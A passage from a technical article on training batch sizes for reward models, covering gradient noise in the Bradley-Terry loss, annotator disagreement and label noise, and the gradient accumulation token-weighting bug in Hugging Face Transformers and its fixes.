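B_opt = (βb / γc)^(1/(β+γ)) × D^(γ/(β+γ))

The optimal batch size does not depend on model size because the formula gives model size a separate term. This is an assumption, but it agrees with the earlier experiments. Schaipp fitted the constants to a public collection of about 3,000 pretraining runs, keeping the best learning rate for each combination of model, batch size and data. The fit gave B_opt = 0.667 × D^0.566.

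The formula's practical advantage is that its fit also uses runs at poor batch sizes. Fitting it to only 28% of the runs, with two batch sizes for each combination of model and data, changed the exponent only from 0.566 to 0.555. On the same reduced data, fitting a line through the best batch size in each group gave an exponent of 0.21. Schaipp also estimates that batch sizes within roughly a fourfold range waste at most 5% of the compute.

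The formula predicts the loss itself less well. The fitted L₀ is close to zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough data could predict text perfectly. Schaipp points out this flaw, and got the fourfold range only by fitting a separate curve for each model and token budget.

Estimates of the optimal batch size agree fairly well for small training runs but differ more for large ones. For a run of 10 billion tokens, Schaipp's formula gives a batch size of 0.30 million tokens, the one from Bergsma and colleagues gives 0.42 million, and an older one from DeepSeek gives 0.65 million. For a trillion tokens, they give 4.1, 2.5 and 15 million respectively.

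### When the learning rate stays constant

Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the usual trade-off does not hold during the constant phase. They trained five models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters, using batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens and one learning rate for all of them. For the same amount of data, runs with small batches were ahead at first, but runs with larger batches later overtook them.

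The explanation starts from the same Taylor expansion as the 2018 theory. At a fixed learning rate ε, and with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, an update lowers the loss on average only if the batch size B is larger than about ½ε × B_noise. The noise scale B_noise grows during training, so a run with a small constant batch eventually stalls. Each target loss therefore has a minimum batch size, below which the model never reaches it, and an optimal batch size, at which the model reaches it with the least data. Both batch sizes increase as the target loss decreases.

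Zhou and colleagues conclude that the critical batch size no longer applies under this schedule, a stronger claim than their experiment supports. The 2018 theory assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, but Zhou and colleagues used a single rate, which they list as a limitation. A small batch would be expected to stall at a rate that suits a larger one. Zhang and colleagues also held the learning rate constant, but they averaged the weights and found the ordinary trade-off. Poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain the result, because in the runs that Schaipp used, the learning rate was tuned separately for each batch size and intermediate sizes still performed best.

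Zhou and colleagues then tried a growing batch on two larger models, raising it from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and 6 million at intervals of 125 billion tokens. Both models reached a lower training loss and higher scores on two knowledge tests than with a constant batch of 4 million. If all four stages were equally long, the growing schedule used about 12% more updates than the constant one, so it improved the models but did not save steps. Its advantage nearly vanished when they cut the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as Merrill and colleagues did, did not help.

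### Where the studies disagree

Definitions account for most of the spread in the whole-run figures. For 10 billion training tokens, the published fits give the following:

| Measure | Criterion | Batch size in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, Schaipp | lowest loss on a fixed number of tokens | 0.30 million |
| Optimal, Bergsma and colleagues | lowest loss on a fixed number of tokens | 0.42 million |
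| Critical, Zhang and colleagues | 20% more tokens to reach a fixed loss | 0.89 million |
| Critical, Bergsma and colleagues | twice the tokens to reach a fixed loss | 4.0 million |

The largest value is 13 times the smallest, but studies that use the same criterion differ by much less. A reward modeling team with a fixed set of comparisons faces the problem described in the first two rows.

The plateau in the OLMo measurements is harder to reconcile with the other results. Merrill and colleagues measured a local critical batch size, which applies at one point in training, while the power laws describe the best constant batch size for a whole run. In an appendix, they try to connect the two by treating the whole-run value as the average of the local ones. If the local value grew as the square root of the tokens seen so far, the whole-run value would grow the same way and would equal two thirds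 of the final local value. But if the local value leveled off, the whole-run value would level off too. Between 500 billion tokens and the larger model's last checkpoint, at about 2 trillion, the measured critical batch size stayed roughly flat, whereas a power law with exponent 0.47 predicts that it would nearly double.

Part of the plateau may come from the measurement method. A branch with batches of 17 million tokens makes about 120 updates in 2 billion tokens, and one with twice that batch size makes about 60. Branches with larger batches may have had too few updates to recover from the change of settings, and Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer window could give larger critical batch sizes.

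The tolerance of 0.01 is also very loose late in training. A standard formula for pretraining loss, which Schaipp quotes, predicts that the loss falls by less than 0.0002 between 500 and 502 billion tokens. A branch could learn nothing in that window and still pass, so at late checkpoints the test mostly detects whether a larger batch and learning rate disturb the model, not whether the model learns as efficiently. The loose tolerance would make the measured critical batch sizes too high, while the short window would make them too low. Repeating the late measurements with a longer window and a tighter tolerance would show whether the critical batch size really stops growing.

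## What makes up the noise in a Bradley-Terry gradient

The language model studies report critical batch sizes in tokens, and there is no way to convert tokens into comparisons. But the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is simple enough to derive by hand, and the derivation shows where its noise comes from.

### The gradient of one comparison

For a comparison with margin m, the loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). The margin is the difference between two scores, so the chain rule gives

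∇L = −w × (∇r_preferred − ∇r_other), where w = 1 − σ(m)

Here ∇r is the gradient of a response's score with respect to the model's weights. The factor w is the prediction error, the probability the model gave to the label the annotator did not choose. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.31 at a margin of 0.8 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. It never exceeds 1, even though the loss has no upper limit. At a margin of −10 the loss is about 10, but the gradient is only twice as long as with equal scores.

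The subtraction cancels whatever the two score gradients have in common. For the scalar head, the gradient of a score is the hidden state itself. Suppose the two hidden states share a component of length 10, which reflects the prompt and topic, and each also has its own component of length 1, with all three components at right angles. Each score's gradient then has a length of about 10, but their difference has a length of only 1.4. If the model were instead trained to predict a separate rating for each response, the shared component would remain in the gradient, and its variation across prompts would add noise.

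A constant added to all of a prompt's scores gets no gradient, because the derivative of the loss is −w for the preferred score and +w for the other, and these sum to zero. OpenAI therefore shifted InstructGPT's reward model scores after training so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The overall level of the scores can still drift during training because responses share the model's weights. To first order, an SGD update with learning rate ε changes the sum of the two scores by εw(|∇r_preferred|² − |∇r_other|²), which is zero only if the two gradients are equally long. The drift doesn't affect how the model ranks responses to a prompt.

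The cancellation also makes some comparisons affect the gradient much more than others. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that the length of the head's gradient is exactly w times the distance between the two hidden states. It also derives an upper bound of the same form for the rest of the network, assuming that responses with similar hidden states also have similar derivatives. In measurements on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, pairs with nearly the same prediction error had longer gradients when their hidden states were farther apart. Reasoning pairs, in which a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single step, had the shortest gradients on average. Since the total variance tr(Σ) depends on squared lengths, pairs of very different responses contribute most of the noise as well as most of the signal.

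Xie and colleagues propose dividing each comparison's loss by the ratio of this distance to a running average. They tested the change on two small language models and two sets of 80,000 pairs. Average RewardBench accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points, and accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 points. Ordinary gradient clipping gave about half of the reasoning gain in the one setting where they tried it, so part of the benefit may come from limiting large updates.

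### A model with one weight

An example shows how the noise depends on the labels. Suppose that only one response in each comparison cites a source, and that the reward model has a single weight θ, which it adds to that response's score. The model then predicts that annotators will prefer that response with probability p = σ(θ), while the actual probability is q.

By the formula above, the gradient is −(1 − p) if the label favors the source and +p if it doesn't. Its average is −q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p − q. The two possible values are exactly 1 apart, so the variance is that of a coin flip, q(1 − q). The simple noise scale, the variance divided by the squared average, is therefore

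B_simple = q(1 − q) / (q − p)²

With only one weight, the Hessian cancels and this is also the full noise scale. The table follows the model from equal scores to almost the right answer:

| Probability q | At p = 0.5 | Halfway from 0.5 to q | At p = q − 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 900 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 12 | 1,875 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 96 | 2,400 |

A batch of B labels estimates q with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/B), and the noise scale is the batch size at which this error equals the gap between q and p. Disagreement among annotators raises the noise scale by increasing the error, and training raises it by bringing p closer to q. When q is 0.75 and p is 0.74, the noise scale is about 1,875 labels.

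Annotator disagreement matters mostly because it weakens the signal. As q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the variance rises by a factor of 2.7, from 0.09 to 0.24, but the squared gap at p = 0.5 falls by a factor of 16. If annotators split evenly and the model already predicts p = 0.5, the expected gradient is zero and the labels contribute only noise. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons with a loss of the same form. The average gradient for a prompt has an upper bound that depends on how much the preference probabilities vary between pairs of its responses, so a prompt with probabilities all near one half supplies little signal, though its individual gradients need not be small.

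Close to the optimum, the noise scale in this example is about 1 divided by twice the reducible loss, the part of the average loss that better predictions could remove. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) uses an information-theoretic argument to predict the same inverse relationship for language models. At q = 0.75 and p = 0.74, the reducible loss is only 0.00026, but the disagreement keeps the average loss near 0.56. The noise scale can therefore grow a hundredfold while the loss curve looks almost flat.

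### More features

Real responses differ in many ways. Suppose instead that the model has 100 weights for 100 equally common features, and that each comparison involves just one of them. Only 1% of a batch then bears on any given weight, and the noise scale becomes

B_simple = 100 × (q(1 − q)/(q − p)² + 1) − 1

At p = 0.5, this gives noise scales of 155, 399 and 2,499 for q = 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6. Variety in the data raises the noise scale from single digits to the range of batch sizes that reward modeling teams use, although the number of features here is arbitrary.

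If annotators always agree, q = 1 and the noise scale stays at 99 throughout training. The average gradient shrinks as the model improves, but the gradients of single comparisons shrink in proportion. In this example, the noise scale therefore grows only because annotators disagree. If some features were rarer than others, the noise scale could grow even with unanimous labels, because the model would learn the common features first and the rare ones have a higher noise scale.

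### Next-token prediction differs in degree

The Bradley-Terry probability is a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, applied to two scores. A language model applies the same function to one score for every token in its vocabulary. The derivative of the next-token loss with respect to a token's score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that token came next. If the text continues with token i with probability qᵢ and the model predicts pᵢ, the noise scale of these derivatives is

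(1 − Σqᵢ²) / Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)²

With two tokens, this reduces to the one-weight model's formula. Text is unpredictable in much the same way that annotators are, so next-token training also has noise that better predictions can't remove, and its noise scale also grows near the optimum.

The gradient from a 1,000-token text is an average of 999 such terms, while the gradient from a comparison has only one. If the terms were independent, the noise scale would be 999 times smaller when counted in texts than in tokens. Tokens in one text are related, so the real reduction is smaller. McCandlish and colleagues expected generative models to have smaller noise scales than classifiers on the same data because each example may supply more information, and their results on photographs of house numbers matched this expectation.

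A reward model is a two-class classifier, so results on classifiers may be a better guide than those on language models. Aach and colleagues recorded the noise scale in 433 training runs. It reached tens of thousands of images for a classifier but only hundreds for an image generator. For the classifier, the noise scale tended to overestimate the critical batch size, but much less so when they used the original definition of the critical batch size instead of a stricter one. They also confirmed the 2018 finding that model size has little effect on the noise scale at a given training loss, using models whose learning rates carry over between sizes. If that holds for reward models, a team could measure the noise scale on a small one.

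None of the 433 runs used a preference loss. Two searches of preprints, but not the wider web, found no measured noise scale for the Bradley-Terry loss or any other preference loss, so any value for reward modeling is currently a guess.

### Pairs the model has already learned

As the model becomes confident about a comparison, w falls toward zero and the comparison drops out of the gradient. Suppose that in a batch of 64, the model has settled 56 comparisons, each with w = 0.02, and gets the other 8 badly wrong, with w = 0.9. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would average out noise as well:

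(Σw)² / Σw² = 8.32² / 6.50 ≈ 10.6

The formula assumes that the gradient differences are independent and similar in length. When their lengths differ, as Xie and colleagues found they do, w times the length should replace w, and the effective number will usually be even smaller.

The program still divides by 64, so w now averages 0.13, down from 0.5 when all scores were equal. Updates shrink accordingly under SGD, but Adam largely compensates by dividing by the recent size of the gradients.

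*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as implicit hard-example mining, meaning that training concentrates on the comparisons the model has not yet learned. But w is also large for comparisons with unusual or mistaken labels. If a model correctly predicts a 90% chance of the majority label for 100 similar comparisons, about 90 have w = 0.1 and 10 have w = 0.9. The gradients of the two groups then have a total weight of about 9 each and point in opposite directions. The model has nothing left to learn from these comparisons, yet each of the 10 with minority labels produces a gradient nine times as long as each of the others. Late in training, a batch may therefore have few effective comparisons partly because a few surprising labels dominate it.

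### How often annotators disagree

Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions under which q follows the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it before comparing. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who prefer a response is exactly the sigmoid of the difference in true values. The same formula fits annotators who share a single value scale but whose judgments vary at random.

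Two annotators who judge a pair independently disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the label variance q(1 − q). The average label variance over a dataset is therefore half the disagreement rate, whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies an average variance of 0.137. A separate group who produced none of the data agreed 77.3% of the time, which implies 0.114. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports only 56.0% agreement about which of two arguments was more persuasive, which implies 0.22. The maximum variance is 0.25, when every label is a coin flip.

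These figures show how much of the gradient noise comes from the labels. When all scores are equal, w is 0.5 for every comparison and the label determines only the gradient's sign. If the length of the gradient difference is unrelated to q, labels account for 0.137/0.25, or 55%, of the variance at an agreement rate of 72.6%. The other 45% comes from which texts are in the batch. For a model that predicts q perfectly, labels account for all of the variance.

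A team with money for more labels can collect more labels on the same pairs or label new pairs. Averaging three labels per pair cuts only the label part of the noise, so early in training it reduces the total variance by 37%. Labeling three times as many pairs, and tripling the batch to match, reduces it by 67%. The two reductions become equal as the model approaches the optimum, though new pairs also train it on more texts.

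Agreement rates from different datasets are hard to compare. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analyzed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two experts and two crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them, but this figure can't go into the formula for label variance because annotators could also declare a tie or choose between degrees of preference. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 26% of the labels in a filtered version of the dataset were ties. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely, so the kappa measures agreement in the final dataset rather than how often people agree.

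Larger batches average out disagreement only if it varies at random from label to label. Jha also looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them, which Jha treats as a minimum because these were the easier comparisons. A larger batch of crowdworker labels would estimate the crowdworkers' preferences more precisely, but it would not bring the model closer to the experts' preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or different values instead of measurement error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text formatting.

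Some datasets record how strongly annotators prefer a response, which can help reduce the noise. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotation errors are more common among slight preferences, and it multiplies each comparison's loss by the strength of the preference. In the one-weight model, suppose that half the comparisons are slight preferences with q = 0.6 and half are strong ones with q = 0.9. Tripling the loss on the strong ones lowers the noise scale at p = 0.5 from 3 to about 2. The practical benefit is less clear, because when Xie and colleagues tested this kind of scaling, average accuracy rose by 0.3 points for one model and fell by 0.4 for another.

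### Wrong labels and larger batches

Early in training, when all scores are about equal, flipping a label reverses a comparison's gradient without changing its length. If a random fraction η of the labels is wrong, the average gradient therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. Unless the noise scale was very small to begin with, it grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)²:

| Wrong labels | Increase in the noise scale |
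|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 40% | 25-fold |

Aouad and colleagues tested reward models on labels with a known amount of noise. They drew 300,000 labels at random from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless label. Purely random flips at that rate would raise the noise scale about ninefold. The increase in their experiment was probably smaller, because flips under a Bradley-Terry model occur mostly on close pairs, which contribute less to the signal. The scaling trend they were studying still held, with a slightly looser fit, and they suggest that more comparisons would help average out the noise. The experiment isolated the effect of noisy labels, so it gives no evidence about batch size.

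In the best-known study of batch size and label noise, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added up to 100 randomly labeled copies of images of handwritten digits for every correctly labeled one. A small network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. Noise reduced accuracy less as they raised the batch size from 32 to 256, and not at all when they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss. They argue that gradients from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, so noise reduces the effective batch size. In a separate test on small color photographs, lower learning rates worked better as noise increased, as the 2018 theory would predict for a higher noise scale.

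The advice to use larger batches for noisy labels needs care in reward modeling. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels fixed, so their noisier datasets were also larger. With a fixed set of comparisons, a higher noise scale makes larger batches less wasteful. But in the 2018 theory they still never beat well-tuned small batches, because successive small updates also average out wrong labels.

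In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), raising the batch size from 480 to 7,680 cut the variation of the loss between batches by about 75%, both with clean data and with 50% noise. Averaging 16 times as many independent examples always cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, so this reduction is expected and doesn't show that large batches have a special benefit for noisy data.

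Very large batches may even help a model memorize wrong labels. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a small network trained on the whole dataset at every update initially fitted the wrong labels better than the correct ones, at noise rates of both 5% and 20%. The paper attributes this to every full-batch update pushing the model toward the same wrong labels, while small batches contain different ones each time. The effect was brief, and it requires repeated data, because in a single pass over independent comparisons the model sees each wrong label only once.

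### Comparisons that share texts

Rankings break that independence. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine responses give 36. The top response wins all eight of its own, the next wins seven and loses one, and so on down the list. While all scores are still equal, the sum of the 36 gradients is

−0.5 × (8∇r₁ + 6∇r₂ + 4∇r₃ + 2∇r₄ − 2∇r₆ − 4∇r₇ − 6∇r₈ − 8∇r₉)

where ∇r₁ belongs to the top response and ∇r₉ to the bottom one. The response in the middle wins as often as it loses and drops out, so 36 comparisons come down to a weighted sum of eight score gradients.

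If these gradients vary independently around the prompt's average, a ranking of K responses has the same noise as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) independent comparisons. The 36 comparisons from nine responses then count as 10.8, and the 6 from four responses count as 3.6. In the variance inflation formula for clusters, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the shared texts alone correspond to an average correlation ρ of 1/15 among the m = 36 comparisons. The variance is therefore 1 + 35/15, or about 3.3, times that of independent comparisons. A full InstructGPT batch of 64 prompts and 2,304 comparisons would count as about 690. Anything else a prompt's comparisons share, such as a topic that the model judges badly, would raise the correlation and reduce the effective number of comparisons.

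Extra comparisons for the same prompt reduce only the noise that comes from differences among that prompt's comparisons. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports a comparable share of the gradient variance for a robot-control model that used each observation with 15 random draws. The draws accounted for 21% of the variance, so adding more draws per observation could have removed at most that much. A larger batch of observations reduces both that share and the rest.

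OpenAI put each prompt's comparisons in one batch to prevent overfitting, not to reduce noise. When comparisons were shuffled, a response could contribute to as many as eight updates in a single pass, which had much the same effect as repeated passes. Keeping the comparisons together gave much better accuracy and loss on held-out data. It also saved computation. For a prompt with nine responses, the model processed each response only once, whereas handling the 36 pairs separately would have meant processing 72 texts. With 33,000 training prompts, the whole run took only about 500 updates.

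Shuffling the comparisons reduces gradient noise, because a batch of 2,304 comparisons then comes from nearly as many prompts instead of 64. The InstructGPT result suggests that overfitting can matter more than gradient noise when the data contain rankings. However, OpenAI changed both the number of updates per response and the makeup of the batch, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

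OpenAI also gave each prompt equal weight, which keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. The noise calculation suggests a weighting between this and equal weight per comparison. A ranking of nine responses is worth 10.8 independent comparisons and a ranking of four is worth 3.6, so the least noisy average would give the longer ranking three times the weight of the shorter one. That ratio is one with equal weight per prompt and six with equal weight per comparison. The calculation leaves out differences between prompts, which would move the best ratio closer to one.

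## How gradient accumulation came to weight tokens wrongly

For years, gradient accumulation in widely used language model training code gave a different gradient than one large batch would have. The code averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results, even though the micro-batches contained different numbers of tokens.

### Averaging the averages

Suppose a batch is split into two micro-batches. The first has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and the second has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. The total loss is 10 × 3 + 90 × 2 = 210 over 100 tokens, so the batch's average loss is 2.1. Averaging the two micro-batch averages gives 2.5 instead.

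The same weights apply to the gradient. In the correct average, every token has weight 1/100. In the average of averages, a token in the first micro-batch has weight 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, and a token in the second has weight 1/2 × 1/90 = 1/180. This mean-of-means error makes each token in the short micro-batch count nine times as much as one in the long micro-batch.

The error can also lower the loss. If the short micro-batch had an average loss of 1, the correct value would be 1.9 and the program would get 1.5. In general, if micro-batch k has nₖ tokens and an average loss of ℓₖ,

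wrong loss − correct loss = −Cov(nₖ, ℓₖ) / n̄

where Cov is the covariance across the micro-batches and n̄ is their average number of tokens. The loss comes out too high if the shorter micro-batches have higher average losses, and too low if they have lower ones. Too high is probably more common, because the first tokens of a text have little context to predict them from and make up more of a short text.

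If all micro-batches have the same average loss, the covariance is zero and the wrong formula gives the right loss. The tokens still have the wrong weights, so the gradient is usually wrong. Two runs can therefore have the same loss for a batch but different gradients.

If all micro-batches have the same number of tokens, both the loss and the gradient are correct. The error depends on how much the token counts vary, and they vary proportionally less when micro-batches are larger. Song, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, trained small language models on recorded speech converted to tokens. The standard deviation of sequence length was about 31% of the mean. For the total length of randomly drawn batches of 64 sequences, it was only 3.8%, one eighth as much, as expected from adding 64 independent lengths. The error is therefore largest when each micro-batch holds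 a single sequence, a common choice when memory is short.

### Why the mistake went unnoticed

The faulty recipe, which looks reasonable, divides each micro-batch's loss by the number of accumulation steps before computing its gradient. It appears in the guide to Accelerate, a Hugging Face library for running training on various kinds of hardware. In the forum thread *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asked why the gradients were averaged instead of added, and was told that the loss is usually already an average over the batch, so averaging over the accumulation steps is a natural extension.

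In pretraining, every micro-batch has the same number of targets because developers pack text into sequences of equal length with no padding. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, the number of targets varies between examples, so micro-batches have different counts at almost every update. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning programs inherited the weighting error from pretraining code.

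A developer named Zhaofeng found the problem in 2021, according to *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), an article by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth. The GitHub user Atry also reported it early, in *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used*, an issue filed against Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library. Atry described two samples of 11 and 101 tokens, which have 10 and 100 targets. With one sample per micro-batch, each token of the shorter sample produced a gradient ten times as large as each token of the longer one.

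One maintainer agreed with the description but said that each model calculated its own loss from one micro-batch at a time. Switching every model from an average to a sum would have broken too much existing code. Another replied that the library already divided the loss by the number of steps and that automated tests confirmed the results matched. Such tests can't detect the error if all their examples have the same number of targets. The issue later went stale, even though another user had reported much worse results with accumulation than with a large batch.

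### The 2024 rediscovery

In October 2024, Benjamin Marie showed again that accumulation gave a higher training loss than full batches. Unsloth reproduced this with an effective batch size of 16, split into micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples. More accumulation steps always gave a higher training loss.

One popular explanation was rounding error, since computers add numbers with limited precision. But other researchers had found the same gap when they accumulated gradients in a more precise number format. Unsloth's developers then removed the division by the number of tokens, and the loss curves for all five splits matched, which pointed to the divisor as the cause.

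Unsloth also compared the weights after training with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. The L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) between the adapters from the accumulated and full-batch runs rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of steps increased. Unsloth attributes a distance of 0.0068 to rounding alone, so most of the difference came from the wrong weighting.

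These distances show that the runs ended with different weights, but not that the accumulated models were worse. It is hard to say whether 0.0286 is large without knowing the norm of the adapter's weights. Unsloth's claim that its fix reduces the distance more than tenfold doesn't fit well with the other figures, because 0.0286 is only about four times the distance attributed to rounding.

Unsloth's article also includes a proof that naive accumulation always gives a higher loss, but the proof replaces every sequence's total loss with the same average value. This assumes that a text of 10 tokens has the same total loss as a text of 90, and therefore nine times the loss per token. If both totals were 100, the averages per token would be 10 and 1.11, and the program would report 5.56 instead of 2. Under this assumption the reported loss can never be too low. Shorter texts do tend to have a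 higher loss per token, but the assumption exaggerates this tendency, and the example with a short micro-batch at a loss of 1 shows that the result does not hold in general.

### A shared token count

The fix is to count the targets in all the micro-batches of an update before computing any loss. The Hugging Face developer muellerzr (2024) added this to the Transformers library's Trainer on October 17, 2024. The Trainer now loads all of an update's micro-batches in advance and counts the labels that are not set to −100, the value that marks positions to ignore. It passes this count, `num_items_in_batch`, to the loss function, which divides the sum of each micro-batch's token losses by it. In the first example, the two micro-batches contribute 30/100 and 180/100, which add up to 2.1.

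The effect of the fix depended on the setup. muellerzr compared four micro-batches of 8 with a single batch of 32, before and after the change, and commented that full fine-tuning with padded examples did not seem to be affected. This is consistent with Unsloth's results, because a micro-batch of 8 averages out much of the variation in length that remains with a micro-batch of 1.

The loss function also has to use the count. Each model in Transformers had its own copy of the loss code, so ArthurZucker (2024), another Hugging Face developer, started a companion change that let models accept extra arguments for the loss. A contributor then added the count to the Mistral models in early November, and Liger-Kernel, LinkedIn's library of faster training routines, also needed a new version of its loss.

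Hugging Face's current documentation tells engineers who write their own loss function to include the count as an argument. If they omit it, the Trainer divides the loss by the number of accumulation steps, which brings back the mean-of-means error whenever the loss is an average over tokens.

Other training systems use the same solution. Developers of the fine-tuning library torchtune adopted it that same October in *Normalize CE loss by total number of tokens* (2024). Cerebras' *Training with number of tokens loss scaling* tells users of the company's hardware to count tokens over the whole batch when they accumulate gradients.

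### The same error across GPUs

Data parallelism has the same problem. If each GPU divides its loss by its own token count and the gradients are then averaged across GPUs, tokens on a GPU with short texts get too much weight. Hugging Face's 2024 fix did not cover this case. In *Add DDP token averaging for equivalent non-parallel training similar to #34191*, the GitHub user sbwww pointed out that the fix counted tokens across the micro-batches on one GPU but not across GPUs. The user asked for a count over all GPUs and noted that fairseq, an older Facebook library, already had one.

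Correcting the loss across several GPUs takes one more step than on a single GPU. Limozin and colleagues wrote out the correction for OpenRLHF, a library for fine-tuning and RLHF. Each GPU sums its own token losses, and the GPUs exchange token counts to get the total. Each GPU then divides its sum by that total and multiplies by the number of GPUs, because averaging the gradients later divides by that number. With the two example micro-batches on separate GPUs, the losses are 30/100 × 2 = 0.6 and 180/100 × 2 = 3.6, which average to 2.1.

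Training programs based on the Trainer now have an `average_tokens_across_devices` option. Sentence Transformers' *Training Arguments* lists it as off by default, so engineers using several GPUs should check the setting in their version.

### How much it affects results

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented language models, is often cited first as evidence that the error matters. Early in the project, the developers noticed that models trained with their own code did worse than models trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPU chips. They found that the gap was "largely due to" how Transformers averaged the loss, but did not report how much of it the error explained.

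*Tulu 3* switched to a sum of token losses with no divisor, which gives every token the same weight however the batch is split across the hardware. This makes the gradient much larger, so the switch required a search for a new learning rate. The paper reports that equal weight per token generally worked better on early versions of the data. The final 8-billion-parameter model used 128 examples per update on 32 GPUs, or four per GPU. With so few examples on each, token counts would have varied a good deal between GPUs.

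Limozin and colleagues did isolate the effect. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 46,000 problems with worked solutions, using OpenRLHF, and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests and one test of general knowledge. They repeated every configuration three times with different random seeds:

| Configuration | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 48.3 | 0.8 |
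| Token weighting fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |

Fixing the token weighting raised the score by 0.8 points on its own and by 0.6 points when added to the other fix. With three runs per configuration, the first difference is about 1.2 times its standard error and the second about 2.3 times. The benefit is small but probably real. The fix also made the training loss vary less from update to update.

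The optimizer fault did much more damage. DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, can keep the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory to save GPU memory. From September 2024, a misplaced line of code copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to main memory, so the optimizer never received the rest. With 8 accumulation steps, for example, the program would process the whole batch but update the model using only one eighth of it. Limozin and colleagues submitted a correction, which DeepSpeed's developers accepted. The fault didn't depend on the loss function, so it could have affected a pairwise loss as well.

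Several papers reported that new methods beat supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but the fine-tuned models they used for comparison were trained with the faulty code. With both faults fixed, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beat every new method that Limozin and colleagues evaluated on mathematics tests. As of April 2026, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, another popular fine-tuning library, still had the weighting error.

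Unequal weights are not always harmful. Song and colleagues compared the usual loss, which divides by each batch's own token count, with one that divides by a fixed number. They used no accumulation, so the losses differed in how much a token counted from one update to the next. With shuffled batches, the two losses gave nearly the same perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better), 31.857 and 31.856.

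They also grouped sequences of similar length into the same batch during the first pass. Tokens in the shortest quarter of the sequences then counted about 2.9 times as much as tokens in the longest quarter. With this grouping, the usual loss gave a perplexity of 31.682, better than the 31.880 with equal token weights. The difference is only 0.6%, and it comes from one small speech model.

### Is equal weight per example a legitimate choice?

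When the fix became public, some readers doubted that the old behavior was a bug. In the Hacker News discussion *Bugs in LLM Training*, xcodevn called it a feature because it gave every example equal weight, while the corrected code gave every token equal weight. oergiR replied that this isn't really a choice, since only the corrected loss maximizes the probability of the data. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which every token counts once.

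The reply from oergiR goes too far, because developers often choose to weight examples equally. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists an average per sequence as the standard in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that weighting tokens equally lets long responses dominate the loss, and that changing this setting alone can determine whether a model learns to answer concisely or to ramble.

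But the old code did not reliably weight examples equally. It gave equal weight to micro-batches, and a micro-batch is an accident of how much memory is available. Take four texts of 10, 30, 60 and 100 tokens, processed in that order. The table gives each text's share of the total weight under the old code:

| Layout | 10 tokens | 30 tokens | 60 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One micro-batch of four | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
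| Two micro-batches of two | 12.5% | 37.5% | 18.75% | 31.25% |
| Four micro-batches of one | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

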